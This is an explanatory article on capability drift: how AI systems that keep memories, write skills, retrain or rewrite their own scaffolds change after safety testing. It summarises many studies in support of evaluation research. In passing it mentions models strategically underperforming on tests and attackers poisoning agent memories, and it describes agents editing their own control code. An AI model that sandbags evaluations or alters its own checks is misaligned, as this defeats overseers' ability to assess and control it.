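# Capability Drift in Deployed AI Systems That Learn Through Memory and Continual Training

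## How AI systems change after release

Capability drift is a change, up or down, in what an AI system can do since it was assessed. It matters mainly for safety testing. Developers and government institutes test new systems for dangerous abilities before release, and decisions about who may use a system and with what safeguards rest partly on the results. This works well if the system stays the same after testing. However, many assistants and agents now keep notes between conversations or write procedures for later reuse, and some developers retrain the underlying network on what users do with it. After some months of use, such a system may be able to do tasks it failed in testing, or fail at tasks it could do before.

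### Models, weights and the usual order of work

The central part of an AI system is its model, which today is nearly always a neural network. A neural network consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, and the finished weights determine how the model responds to a given input.

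The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages. Developers collect and clean data. They pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples or rewards for good outputs. Then they combine the model with other components, release the product, and monitor and update it.

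The fourth stage turns a model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system includes the model's memory, tools and instructions, as well as its scaffold, the software that lets the model plan and act in a loop. A system can therefore change considerably while its model stays the same.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual development sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the model's weights do not change as people use it. Developers improve their models in separate rounds, in which they gather feedback, then train, test and release a new version.

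Because of the freeze, testers can treat one snapshot (the exact state of a system at one moment, including its weights, memory, skills and scaffold) as representative of every copy in use until the next release. Much safety work depends on this. Chan warned in the talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

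### What testers measure

Barez gives a typical question for an assessment of dangerous capabilities, which is whether the model could meaningfully help somebody develop a biological weapon. Experts give the model increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information it returns, and write a report.

Tests of an AI system can measure its capabilities, meaning what it can do when made to try, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests. A model that refuses to write malware until someone finds the right wording has the capability and a fragile propensity to refuse. Because refusals can hide capabilities, developers also test versions that have not yet been trained to be harmless.

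Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) places models inside scaffolds that guide them through repeated attempts, or has several instances criticise one another's answers. It believes that without such work, testers may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get a model to do. Because testers can't try everything, the guidelines of the testing organisation METR (2024) propose that they do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and separate those that a little more work would probably fix from the rest.

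*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's capability figure is a lower bound, because an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more out of the same model. Some models also underperform strategically when tested. An assessment can therefore understate a system's capabilities at release, and those capabilities then change as the system learns.

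### Levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, gives the most useful classification of learning after release. It sorts systems by where the learning is stored. The context window is the text a model can take in at once, and a session is everything that happens within one window.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long the change lasts | Examples |
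|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that answers each query independently |
| In-context | The text accumulated in the current session | Until the session ends | A chat of several turns |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Memory in chat products, agents' skill files, document retrieval |
| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters, chiefly its weights | Across sessions | Retraining on live use, test-time training (weight updates made during a task) |

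Real systems combine these levels. An assistant whose developer retrains it every night can also keep notes, and it will almost certainly learn within a conversation too. The levels also overlap slightly. Document retrieval belongs with storage, for instance, but Pacchiardi and colleagues treat updating a retrieval index as partly parameter-based.

They also count changes to an agent's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect, as parameter-based. This grouping is awkward in practice because a scaffold is ordinary code. An engineer can read it, compare it with earlier versions and restore them, but none of this is easy with retrained weights. Below, "parameter-based learning" refers only to changes to weights, and scaffold changes are named separately.

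Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines continual learning more narrowly, counting only weight changes. On this view, a chatbot that recalls a user's name is only looking it up. Someone can delete a harmful document from the memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This is a good reason to worry more about weights when considering how to repair damage. It seems a weaker reason to ignore memory when judging whether an earlier assessment still describes the system. If a stored procedure makes a task feasible, the old test result is out of date even if the weights haven't changed.

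The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes updates as ranging from legible, like a text file, to inscrutable, and from bounded to able to move a system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. An update that is both inscrutable and unbounded is the worst case for an assessor, and weight changes are the most likely source of such updates.

### State, output and trajectory

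A little notation makes the levels precise. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its state, z, which bundles together whatever carries the past into the present: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights. At each turn the system receives an input x, produces an output y and gets some feedback r from its surroundings, such as a user's correction or an error message. An update rule, call it U, then produces the next state:

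z(next) = U(z, x, y, r)

With in-context learning, U adds text to the session. With storage-based learning it can also write to a file, and with parameter-based learning it alters the weights. The output itself is a random draw from a probability distribution:

y ~ p(· | z, x)

The dot stands for any possible output, and the expression gives the probability of each output given the state z and the input x. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same x always gives the same probabilities, for any user on any day.

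Suppose a company uses a coding agent with fixed weights, θ, and a file of notes, m, so its state between sessions is the pair (θ, m). On the first day the file is empty. An engineer asks the agent to repair some failing payment tests and install the fix on a trial server. The engineer runs this request ten times from the same starting point, and the agent succeeds three times (the figures in this example are invented). In most of the failed runs, it never discovers that the test database has to start first.

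During ordinary work that week the agent issues a command (y), gets an error message back (r), and writes a line about the database into its notes. Other lines follow. A month later the file holds forty of them, and the engineer repeats the experiment with the identical request. Now eight runs in ten succeed:

p(success | θ, empty file, x) ≈ 0.3

p(success | θ, forty notes, x) ≈ 0.8

θ and x are the same in both lines, so the notes cause the whole difference. An evaluator who obtained the bare model from its developer and retested it would find about three successes in ten, and might reasonably report that nothing had changed. Deleting the notes file would also restore the old success rate.

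Because outputs are random, one failure in the first week and one success in the fifth would have shown very little. Even ten runs on each side are rather few, because if the notes had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7 times in 100.

An agent's notes can also do harm. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple software call and stores it as a fixed procedure, which then blocks any better solution.

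The full state is too large to compare across systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues condense it into a profile of capabilities and propensities. They call the way this profile changes as experience accumulates the system's trajectory, and they want evaluators to assess trajectories instead of a single snapshot. The profile excludes particular facts, such as a memorised access key, and the system's tools and permissions, because they argue that both affect behaviour only in specific situations. The distinction between particular facts and capabilities is hard to draw in the example above. Each note records a fact about one company's servers, yet together the notes make feasible a job that mostly was not feasible before.

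A system's outputs also affect its later inputs, because users react to what it has just done and agents often choose their own next steps. Two copies of the same snapshot can therefore drift apart even when their owners initially planned to use them for similar work.

### What counts as capability drift

Write C(z, e) for a system's score on a fixed set of tasks, where e stands for the elicitation: the prompts, the tools, the amount of computation allowed. If z₀ is the snapshot that testers assessed and z₁ is a later state, capability drift is

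C(z₁, e) − C(z₀, e)

with e the same both times. The result can be positive for some tasks and negative for others. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several patterns, among them a system that becomes proficient in one domain at the expense of the rest, and one whose gains in a single ability spill over into seemingly unrelated ones.

Better elicitation of an unchanged system involves no learning after release. It gives a different quantity, C(z₀, e′) − C(z₀, e), which can be large. AISI has a simulated network for hacking tests, called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The budget also affects measured trends. The Decoder, reporting AISI's results, gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days for the length of cyber tasks that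 leading models can handle with 50 million tokens, and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

Comparing scores from different dates can mix the effect of drift with the effect of changed test conditions. If testers allow 2 million tokens at release and 50 million a year later, a higher score may reflect drift, the larger token budget, or both. Testers can separate the two effects by running the old snapshot again under the new conditions, provided someone kept it.

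Drift is change in a system's state that results from the system's own history. The coding agent's notes count as drift because they stay with the system and are available for the next request, whoever makes it, whereas a tester's prompts are gone when the test ends. The notes do resemble elicitation, since a diligent tester might have written the same forty lines on the first day. An assessment that allowed for such help at the outset might therefore still hold after a month, with the drift falling within its margin.

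Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by the developer from their definition, along with fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) that a user orders, because neither is a continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. Either may well change capabilities more than a month of notes would. The distinction matters for safety because somebody decides to make these changes and so has an occasion to test the result, whereas drift may provide no such occasion.

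Changes in propensity need to be tracked separately from changes in capability. Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update as users accept or reject its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about exploiting them, which is capability drift. Other users push back against its refusals, often with good cause, and it gradually refuses less, which is a change in propensity. CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it illustrates how an assessment could become outdated but is not evidence of how often this happens.

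"Drift" has other meanings in the literature. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, memory drift means that stored knowledge gradually becomes inaccurate. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses the same phrase for a security threat in which attackers plant or contaminate an agent's memories. Either might cause capability drift, but an agent's capabilities can also grow while its notes stay accurate and free of tampering.

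### One instance or all of them

An instance is one running copy of a system with its own history, such as one person's assistant. In-context learning naturally stays with the instance. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can stay there too, or the developer can pool it across instances, so that what the system learns from one user changes its behaviour for everyone.

When learning stays local, one release becomes a different system for each user, and an assessor who tests one instance learns little about the others. Pooled learning produces a single changing system that the developer can retest at intervals, but a bad update reaches every user. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a notes file shared by several agents working on the same project.

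Testing in advance is difficult in either case. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators could fabricate a memory store as large as those in deployed systems, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up in a real one over months.

Practically every chat product uses in-context learning. Storage-based learning is also widespread. *DriftGuard* calls persistent memory a standard component of production-grade agents, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions and reorganises what agents remember. Parameter-based learning is much rarer. Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and in May Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after release as a matter of research.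 The coding company Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company ships a model retrained on users' responses as often as every five hours.

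## Experiments on memory and skill libraries

Storage-based learning is the easiest form of post-release learning to study by experiment. Because the weights stay fixed, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without its store and compare the scores. Agents with memory tend to do better when their tasks share something worth learning. On ordinary tasks they gain little or nothing, and sometimes they end up worse than they began. Many published gains also include effects unrelated to memory.

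### The basic comparison

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set out the comparison most clearly. An agent works through a sequence of tasks twice. In the stateful run it keeps everything it has accumulated, and in the stateless run it meets each task fresh. The gain on task t is the difference between the two rewards:

g(t) = r_stateful(t) − r_stateless(t)

A task that is hard for the model is hard in both runs, so difficulty cancels out. Without the stateless run, a rising success rate might only mean that the easier tasks came later. The formula applies the earlier definition of capability drift at every task, with the stateless agent as the assessed snapshot.

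Because their tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (R_stateful − R_stateless) / (R_max − R_stateless)

If a fresh agent averages 0.40 out of a possible 1 and the agent with memory averages 0.55, the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%, although the success rate has risen by only 15 percentage points.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so remembering the layout helps it score higher. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, which makes part of the agent's knowledge false.

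### How an attempt becomes a lesson

*DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such memory, used by an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Each attempt leaves a record of the instruction, the pages the agent saw, the actions it took and whether it succeeded. When an attempt succeeds, the language model uses the record to write a small program with parameters in place of the task's specific details. For example, a record of filling in one form becomes a function that finds the right fields, enters the values it is given and submits the form. The model also writes a label describing the pages and tasks that the program suits.

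After a failure, the model judges whether the same plan would have worked with different operations on the page. If so, the lesson goes into the library of programs. If the plan itself was wrong, the model writes a note containing the mistake, a better principle and a way to check for the problem next time.

When a new task arrives, the system fetches the entries whose labels match the instruction and the current page. The system adds notes to the context window as text, while the agent runs programs directly. Failures during reuse inform the next revision of the library, which also removes duplicates.

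Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the reuse step as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here M(x) is what the system retrieves from the store M for task x, the square brackets mean that the system puts the retrieved lessons in the prompt with the task, and π_θ is the model with fixed weights θ. A stored lesson therefore affects the output only if the system retrieves it and the model acts on it. Zhao and colleagues also separate offline methods, which fill the store from a fixed dataset and then freeze it, from online methods, which keep adding to it during use. Of the two, only online methods can cause drift after release, because their store keeps changing.

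### Gains with memory

Three early systems established forms of storage that later work still uses. Reflexion (2023) kept written reflections on past attempts, Voyager (2023) kept a library of skills, and ExpeL (2024) kept lessons drawn from multiple tasks. Among their best-known successors, Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable routines from past attempts, ReasoningBank distills lessons as the agent works, and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) updates a playbook after each task.

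Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method, and all of them improved on average, with normalised gains from 6.2% to 25.4%. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, which keeps the whole record of earlier tasks in the context window. With GPT-5.4, that method gained 20.1% at $18.40 per run, while ACE gained 8.6% at $62.80, the highest cost of any system. Most of the top system's gain came from sales forecasting, radio monitoring and the database task. In epidemiology, software engineering and poker, its stateful and stateless curves largely overlapped.

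In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that raw records work better than distilled lessons. They compared several memory methods with an agent that had no memory and with one given the logs of past attempts in its prompt. AppWorld simulates a set of everyday apps, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text form. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

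| Test and model | No memory | Raw logs | Agent Workflow Memory | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 68 | 65 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 14 | 23 | 19 | 13 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 68 | 74 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 54 | 90 | 65 | 79 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 52 | 81 | 48 | 60 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 81 | 73 |

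Averaged over the seven rows, Agent Workflow Memory adds about 2 points, ACE about 4 (mostly from a single row), and raw logs about 14. The past attempts clearly contained useful information, and distilling them lost much of it.

Other systems do better with processed memories. Liu and colleagues' web agent solved 52.8% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, 7.3 points more than the same agent without skills. *SCLATE* (2026) ran agents through 30 simulated workdays, and for every model, every memory arrangement beat the corresponding agent without memory. But no single memory system was best for all models, and the scaffold mattered a good deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 59.8% in one scaffold with its built-in memory and 46.0% in another. Evidence on ReasoningBank is thinner. *MemGuard* (2026) found that ReasoningBank reduced some of the agent's exploration late in a stream, and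 that a method which also stores verification signals reduced the number of steps further.

These tests mostly use related tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ordinary ones instead. The agents solved up to 20 existing smartphone-assistant tasks or 40 existing software-engineering tasks in one continuous session. Conversation, files and any notes carried over between tasks, so the experiment covers in-context and storage-based learning together. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 points of its score on fresh starts, and GPT-5.4 within 0.3. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points.

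Agents became less reliable in ways that average scores did not show. In eight of nine comparisons, the share of tasks they solved on every one of several attempts fell. For GPT-5.4 on the software tasks, it fell by 7.6 points while average success barely changed. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once also barely changed. This is mildly reassuring for anyone assessing dangerous capabilities, because experience with a few dozen ordinary tasks did not noticeably widen the range of things the agents could do.

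### Skills that agents write for themselves

A skill library can raise performance if its contents are good. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave agents packages of instructions and code that people had prepared for 87 professional tasks. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the seven cybersecurity tasks it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, and on one intrusion-detection task it rose from 0% to 81.5%. These results show how much a fixed model can improve through its files alone, but they do not measure drift, because the agents did not learn the skills from experience.

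In a further experiment, skills written by the agents themselves lowered success. One agent read each task and wrote skill packages without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those packages. Compared with using no skills, success fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills written by people raised the same three systems' success by 18 to 25 points.

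Li and colleagues looked for reasons in a small set of runs chosen for their extreme results. In one, the agent's package listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres and hard-coded the conversion. The solving agents trusted the script and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The testers later changed their checker to also accept the millimetre interpretation, so this failure is partly an artefact. Claude wrote the skills in the same session as it solved the task, and the writing sometimes used up the effort meant for the task. The clearest success for a self-written skill was due to leakage. The agent that wrote the skill had worked inside the graded environment and listed the exact items that the checker would examine.

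The size of the deficit is doubtful. In 10 of 12 audited runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the solving agent never opened its packages, yet these two models had the largest deficits. Unread packages can't do much harm, so something else about the runs may have differed. Missing runs could account for only about 1 to 3 points. Other measurements of the deficit are smaller. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, records a deficit of 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark, and *Skill∞* (2026) reports 42.9% with self-written skills against 45.5% with none. It seems safe to conclude that writing skills in advance doesn't help much, but not that it lowers scores by ten points.

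Agents can still learn useful skills from practice. In *Skill∞*, repeatedly revising skills raised the score on the same benchmark to 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for agents using skills written by people. Without its self-improvement component, the method reached 55.9%. Revision uses computing that the agent without skills does not receive, but the difference from writing skills only once is large. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that self-written skills usually brought no immediate improvement in investment tasks. Its agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, so they could not correct the skill over later tasks.

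### Stale, misrouted and overwritten memories

A lesson can be correct when an agent writes it and still cause errors later. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Later tasks reused the script along with its limit. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The agents chose which script to write, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks or the runs, but it is clear how a fixed limit can cause errors. Asawa and colleagues similarly found that after their database changed, agents kept early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

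An agent can get worse even if it adds only useful skills to its library, because it may retrieve them for the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) followed agents through 12 rounds of code repair involving several families of bugs. It held the skills and the decisions to accept them fixed, and varied only which tasks could retrieve which skills. That alone determined whether a skill that was useful for its own family of bugs raised or lowered overall performance.

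Errors in the memory store also persist. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes a memory system for computational chemistry, compared agents with memory on and off and found that those with memory on reproduced the store's mistakes. Correcting the entries fixed the agents' behaviour without any change to the model.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of harm. They studied consolidation, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its past experience into general lessons. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. It then built a memory from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating it after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them. When the model consolidated all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all of them.

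Choosing puzzles that the model already solves makes a decline more likely, since the score can only fall. A follow-up with ten runs on 33 puzzles partly addresses this problem. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The selection may still inflate the first figure, but the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% does not depend on it, because both of those figures come from conditions with memory.

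The researchers then varied the updating procedure. Accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2% with the usual method, in which the model edits existing entries. It was 50.0% when the model could only add entries, and 70.0% when the model also could not see its earlier entries while writing new ones. Keeping the raw attempts gave 76.6%. Most of the damage came from rewriting entries and from letting earlier entries influence new ones.

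Individual memories can mislead an agent when they lose the conditions under which they apply. For example, advice for moving a household object misleads an agent that must also clean it. In a shopping test, one stored routine led the agent to click through pages of results when it should have bought the item. Deleting that routine raised the success rate.

### Whether gains level off

Deployed agents may run for months, so how their performance changes over time matters as much as the level it reaches. Zhang and colleagues gave a general coding agent full control of its own memory over 400 steps. All four models improved and then declined.

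| Model | No memory (%) | Peak (%) | Step 400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck. Comparing the last column with the first is fairer, and by that measure Sonnet 5 still gained 8 points, GLM 5.2 ended level, and the other two lost 10 each. Agent Workflow Memory followed a similar course in the shopping test, where it solved 20% of tasks with no memory, 64% with 8 stored examples, and 20% with 128.

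Other studies found longer-lasting gains. In *MemGuard*, the methods performed similarly at first, but the differences between them grew as the stream continued. *Use and Disuse* (2026) extended two streams from 150 to 300 tasks and reported that its method had higher accuracy in the second half, at about 10% lower cost per task. Liu and colleagues found that success kept increasing as their agent drew on more past attempts. These systems select or organise what they keep, which may explain why their gains lasted longer, though no study compares all of them on one stream.

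Both *MemGuard* and *Use and Disuse* plot cumulative averages, which can make a gain that has levelled off look as if it is still growing. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its first 20 tasks and 60% of all later ones. It stops improving after task 20, but its cumulative average is 56% after 100 tasks and 58% after 200. A plot of the success rate in each successive block of tasks would show the plateau.

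*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is among the longest streams, with 120 professional assignments of five levels each. Agents attempt the assignments in a fixed order and keep their memories throughout. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, completed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it could retry once after feedback. The feedback and retry together added a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. The study did not include runs of the same agents with their memories reset before each assignment, so it can't show how much the memories contributed. Lower success at higher levels doesn't show that learning stopped either, because an agent that fails one level automatically fails all the levels after it.

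Keeping all of an agent's raw history does not reliably solve the problem of bad consolidation. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window to a million tokens, so that agents could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, all three models did worse on the software tasks. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. Zhang and colleagues had found that padding a prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Real history may be more distracting than padding because so much of it looks relevant. Raw records seem to work well while they are fairly short, but it is unclear what an agent should do with a year of them.

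### How much of a gain comes from memory

An agent with memory often does more work on each task. It may call the model to write and choose lessons, read a longer prompt or try several solutions. Extra attempts alone can produce gains as large as those that studies attribute to memory. In *Hippo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 64.3% of tasks per attempt on four WebArena sites, and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. This 9.3-point difference is larger than the gain from Liu and colleagues' skills, although the models and setups differ. The difference is an upper limit on the value of repetition, because a user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt.

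A fair comparison of agents with and without memory gives both the same budget. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) allowed each agent four attempts. One agent without memory averaged 39.25%, but scored 43.00% when the testers counted its best attempt. *EdgeBench* (2026) matched time instead, giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run that kept its experience did better than the best of six separate two-hour runs. This is good evidence that experience helps beyond the benefit of repeated attempts, but the learning took place within a task and may not carry over to the next one.

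Matching the budget can also work in memory's favour. Froger and colleagues' agents produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens in continuous sessions, partly by skipping exploration they had already done. An agent that solves as many tasks with less effort has learned something, even if its accuracy stays flat. (Its total costs may not fall, because the model must still read the longer history.)

Another difficulty is that the StreamBench tasks used in *Use and Disuse* give the agent the correct answer after every prediction, which users seldom do. In one stream, the agent chooses among 50 software interfaces across 300 tasks, so the same answers must recur. It can do well by matching each request to an earlier one and copying the answer. This is a form of learning, but such scores can diverge widely from general ability. In *MemQ* (2026), an agent answering hard science questions scored 98.5%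 in the stream it was learning from and 61.7% on questions it had not seen.

Some tests are designed to require memory. In *MemDelta* (2026), agents answer questions about previous sessions, and without memory they get 2.2% right. A large gain on such a test shows that retrieval works, but it is weak evidence that the agent can now do harder work. *Magnolia* has a related limitation because its answer key comes from the memory store itself.

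Task similarity probably matters most when applying these results to deployed systems. Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks with a hidden structure that agents could learn from experience, while Froger and colleagues' tasks shared only a repository or a simulated phone. The first set of tasks produced gains in every system and the second almost none. An agent that does the same payroll job each week may be closer to the first case. Ordinary task streams can also hide harm from memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that memory caused losses on the AgentCL benchmark that appeared only after its designers controlled how much the tasks let agents reuse.

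*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends holding the model, tasks, context length, retrieval and computing constant, and varying only the accumulated experience. For example, an agent might solve 40 of 100 tasks alone, 46 with the extra computing that its memory system would use but no memory, and 52 with the memory as well. Memory would then account for 6 of the 12 points gained, and the extra computing for the other 6.

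For a safety assessor, the system now exceeds its original assessment by 6 points if the testers allowed the extra computing, and by 12 if they did not. Six of those 12 points were already available on the day of release.

Even the 6 points may be chance. Suppose the agent with memory solved 10 tasks that the agent with equal computing failed, and failed 4 that the other solved. The remaining 86 had the same outcome both times, so they don't help to decide which agent is better. If memory made no difference, each of the 14 changed tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of at least 10 out of 14 going in memory's favour would be

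(1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 1471 / 16384 ≈ 0.09

Doubling this, to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.18, so a difference this big would appear nearly one time in five even if the memory had no effect. With 200 tasks and the same proportions (20 gained, 8 lost), p falls to about 0.04. *MemDelta* uses this kind of paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, on up to 500 questions.

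The calculation treats the tasks as independent, but they are not when they share one memory. A single bad note early in the stream could cause all four losses, and a single good note could cause most of the gains. Froger and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole sequences of tasks, and Asawa and colleagues average five runs, possibly with the tasks in different orders. A hundred tasks in one stream provide less evidence about a memory system than the same tasks spread over ten streams that each start with an empty memory.

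## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Notes and skills change what an agent can look up, but not its program. Some coding agents can also edit the tools, prompts and control code in their own scaffold. In laboratory experiments, such agents have raised their benchmark scores by 8 to 42 points with no change to the model's weights. Most of this gain seems to come from abilities the model already had but couldn't fully use with its crude first scaffold.

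### How the loop works

Coding agents suit these experiments because they edit code, and a scaffold is code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with one deliberately simple agent. It can run commands and edit files, but it can edit a file only by overwriting the whole thing.

In each round, the loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy attempts 10 benchmark tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Every copy that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later edit may build on it.

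The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. One that solves only 20% starts at about 0.05, so the loop still tries it occasionally. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Here a test score takes the place of the proof.

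Other versions choose parents differently. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always build on the best agent so far, judged half on its benchmark score and half on low cost and speed. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.44 for the two earlier methods on software tasks. They instead judge an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants, which gave a correlation of 0.78. They also create a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts, the loop has produced about 55 agents and spent most of its budget testing them.

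Two later systems base their edits on different evidence. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its attempts at two different tasks, or compares its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses no task scores. Its system, ELITE, writes several separate improvements to the same parent, reads the resulting code, and combines the compatible parts. The new version replaces the parent if fixed checks confirm that it runs and can still call its tools.

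### Measured gains

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people, or Polyglot, which has 225 exercises in six programming languages. Testing every new agent on every task would be expensive, so the loops usually use a fixed subset of 50 or 60 tasks.

| System | Model solving the tasks | Test | Start (%) | Best (%) | Length and cost of the search |
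|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0 | 50.0 | 80 rounds, two weeks, about $22,000 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17 | 53 | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0 | 56.7 | 800 task attempts, 517 CPU-hours |
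| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 8,000 task attempts |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, subset | 50.8 | 93.2 | 24 edits, 40 hours on eight H100 chips |

ELITE raised its agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. The Darwin and Huxley methods reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE.

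*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that begins each task with a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run commands. After every step, a short message prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. The method uses no archive and no scoring. On all 500 tasks, it raised the success rate from 59.8% to 63.0% with GPT-5 mini, from 65.0% to 68.4% with GPT-5, from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. The average cost was between 5 and 68 cents per task. With the much weaker GPT-5 Nano, success on 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%, because the model often got stuck in a loop while trying to make tools.

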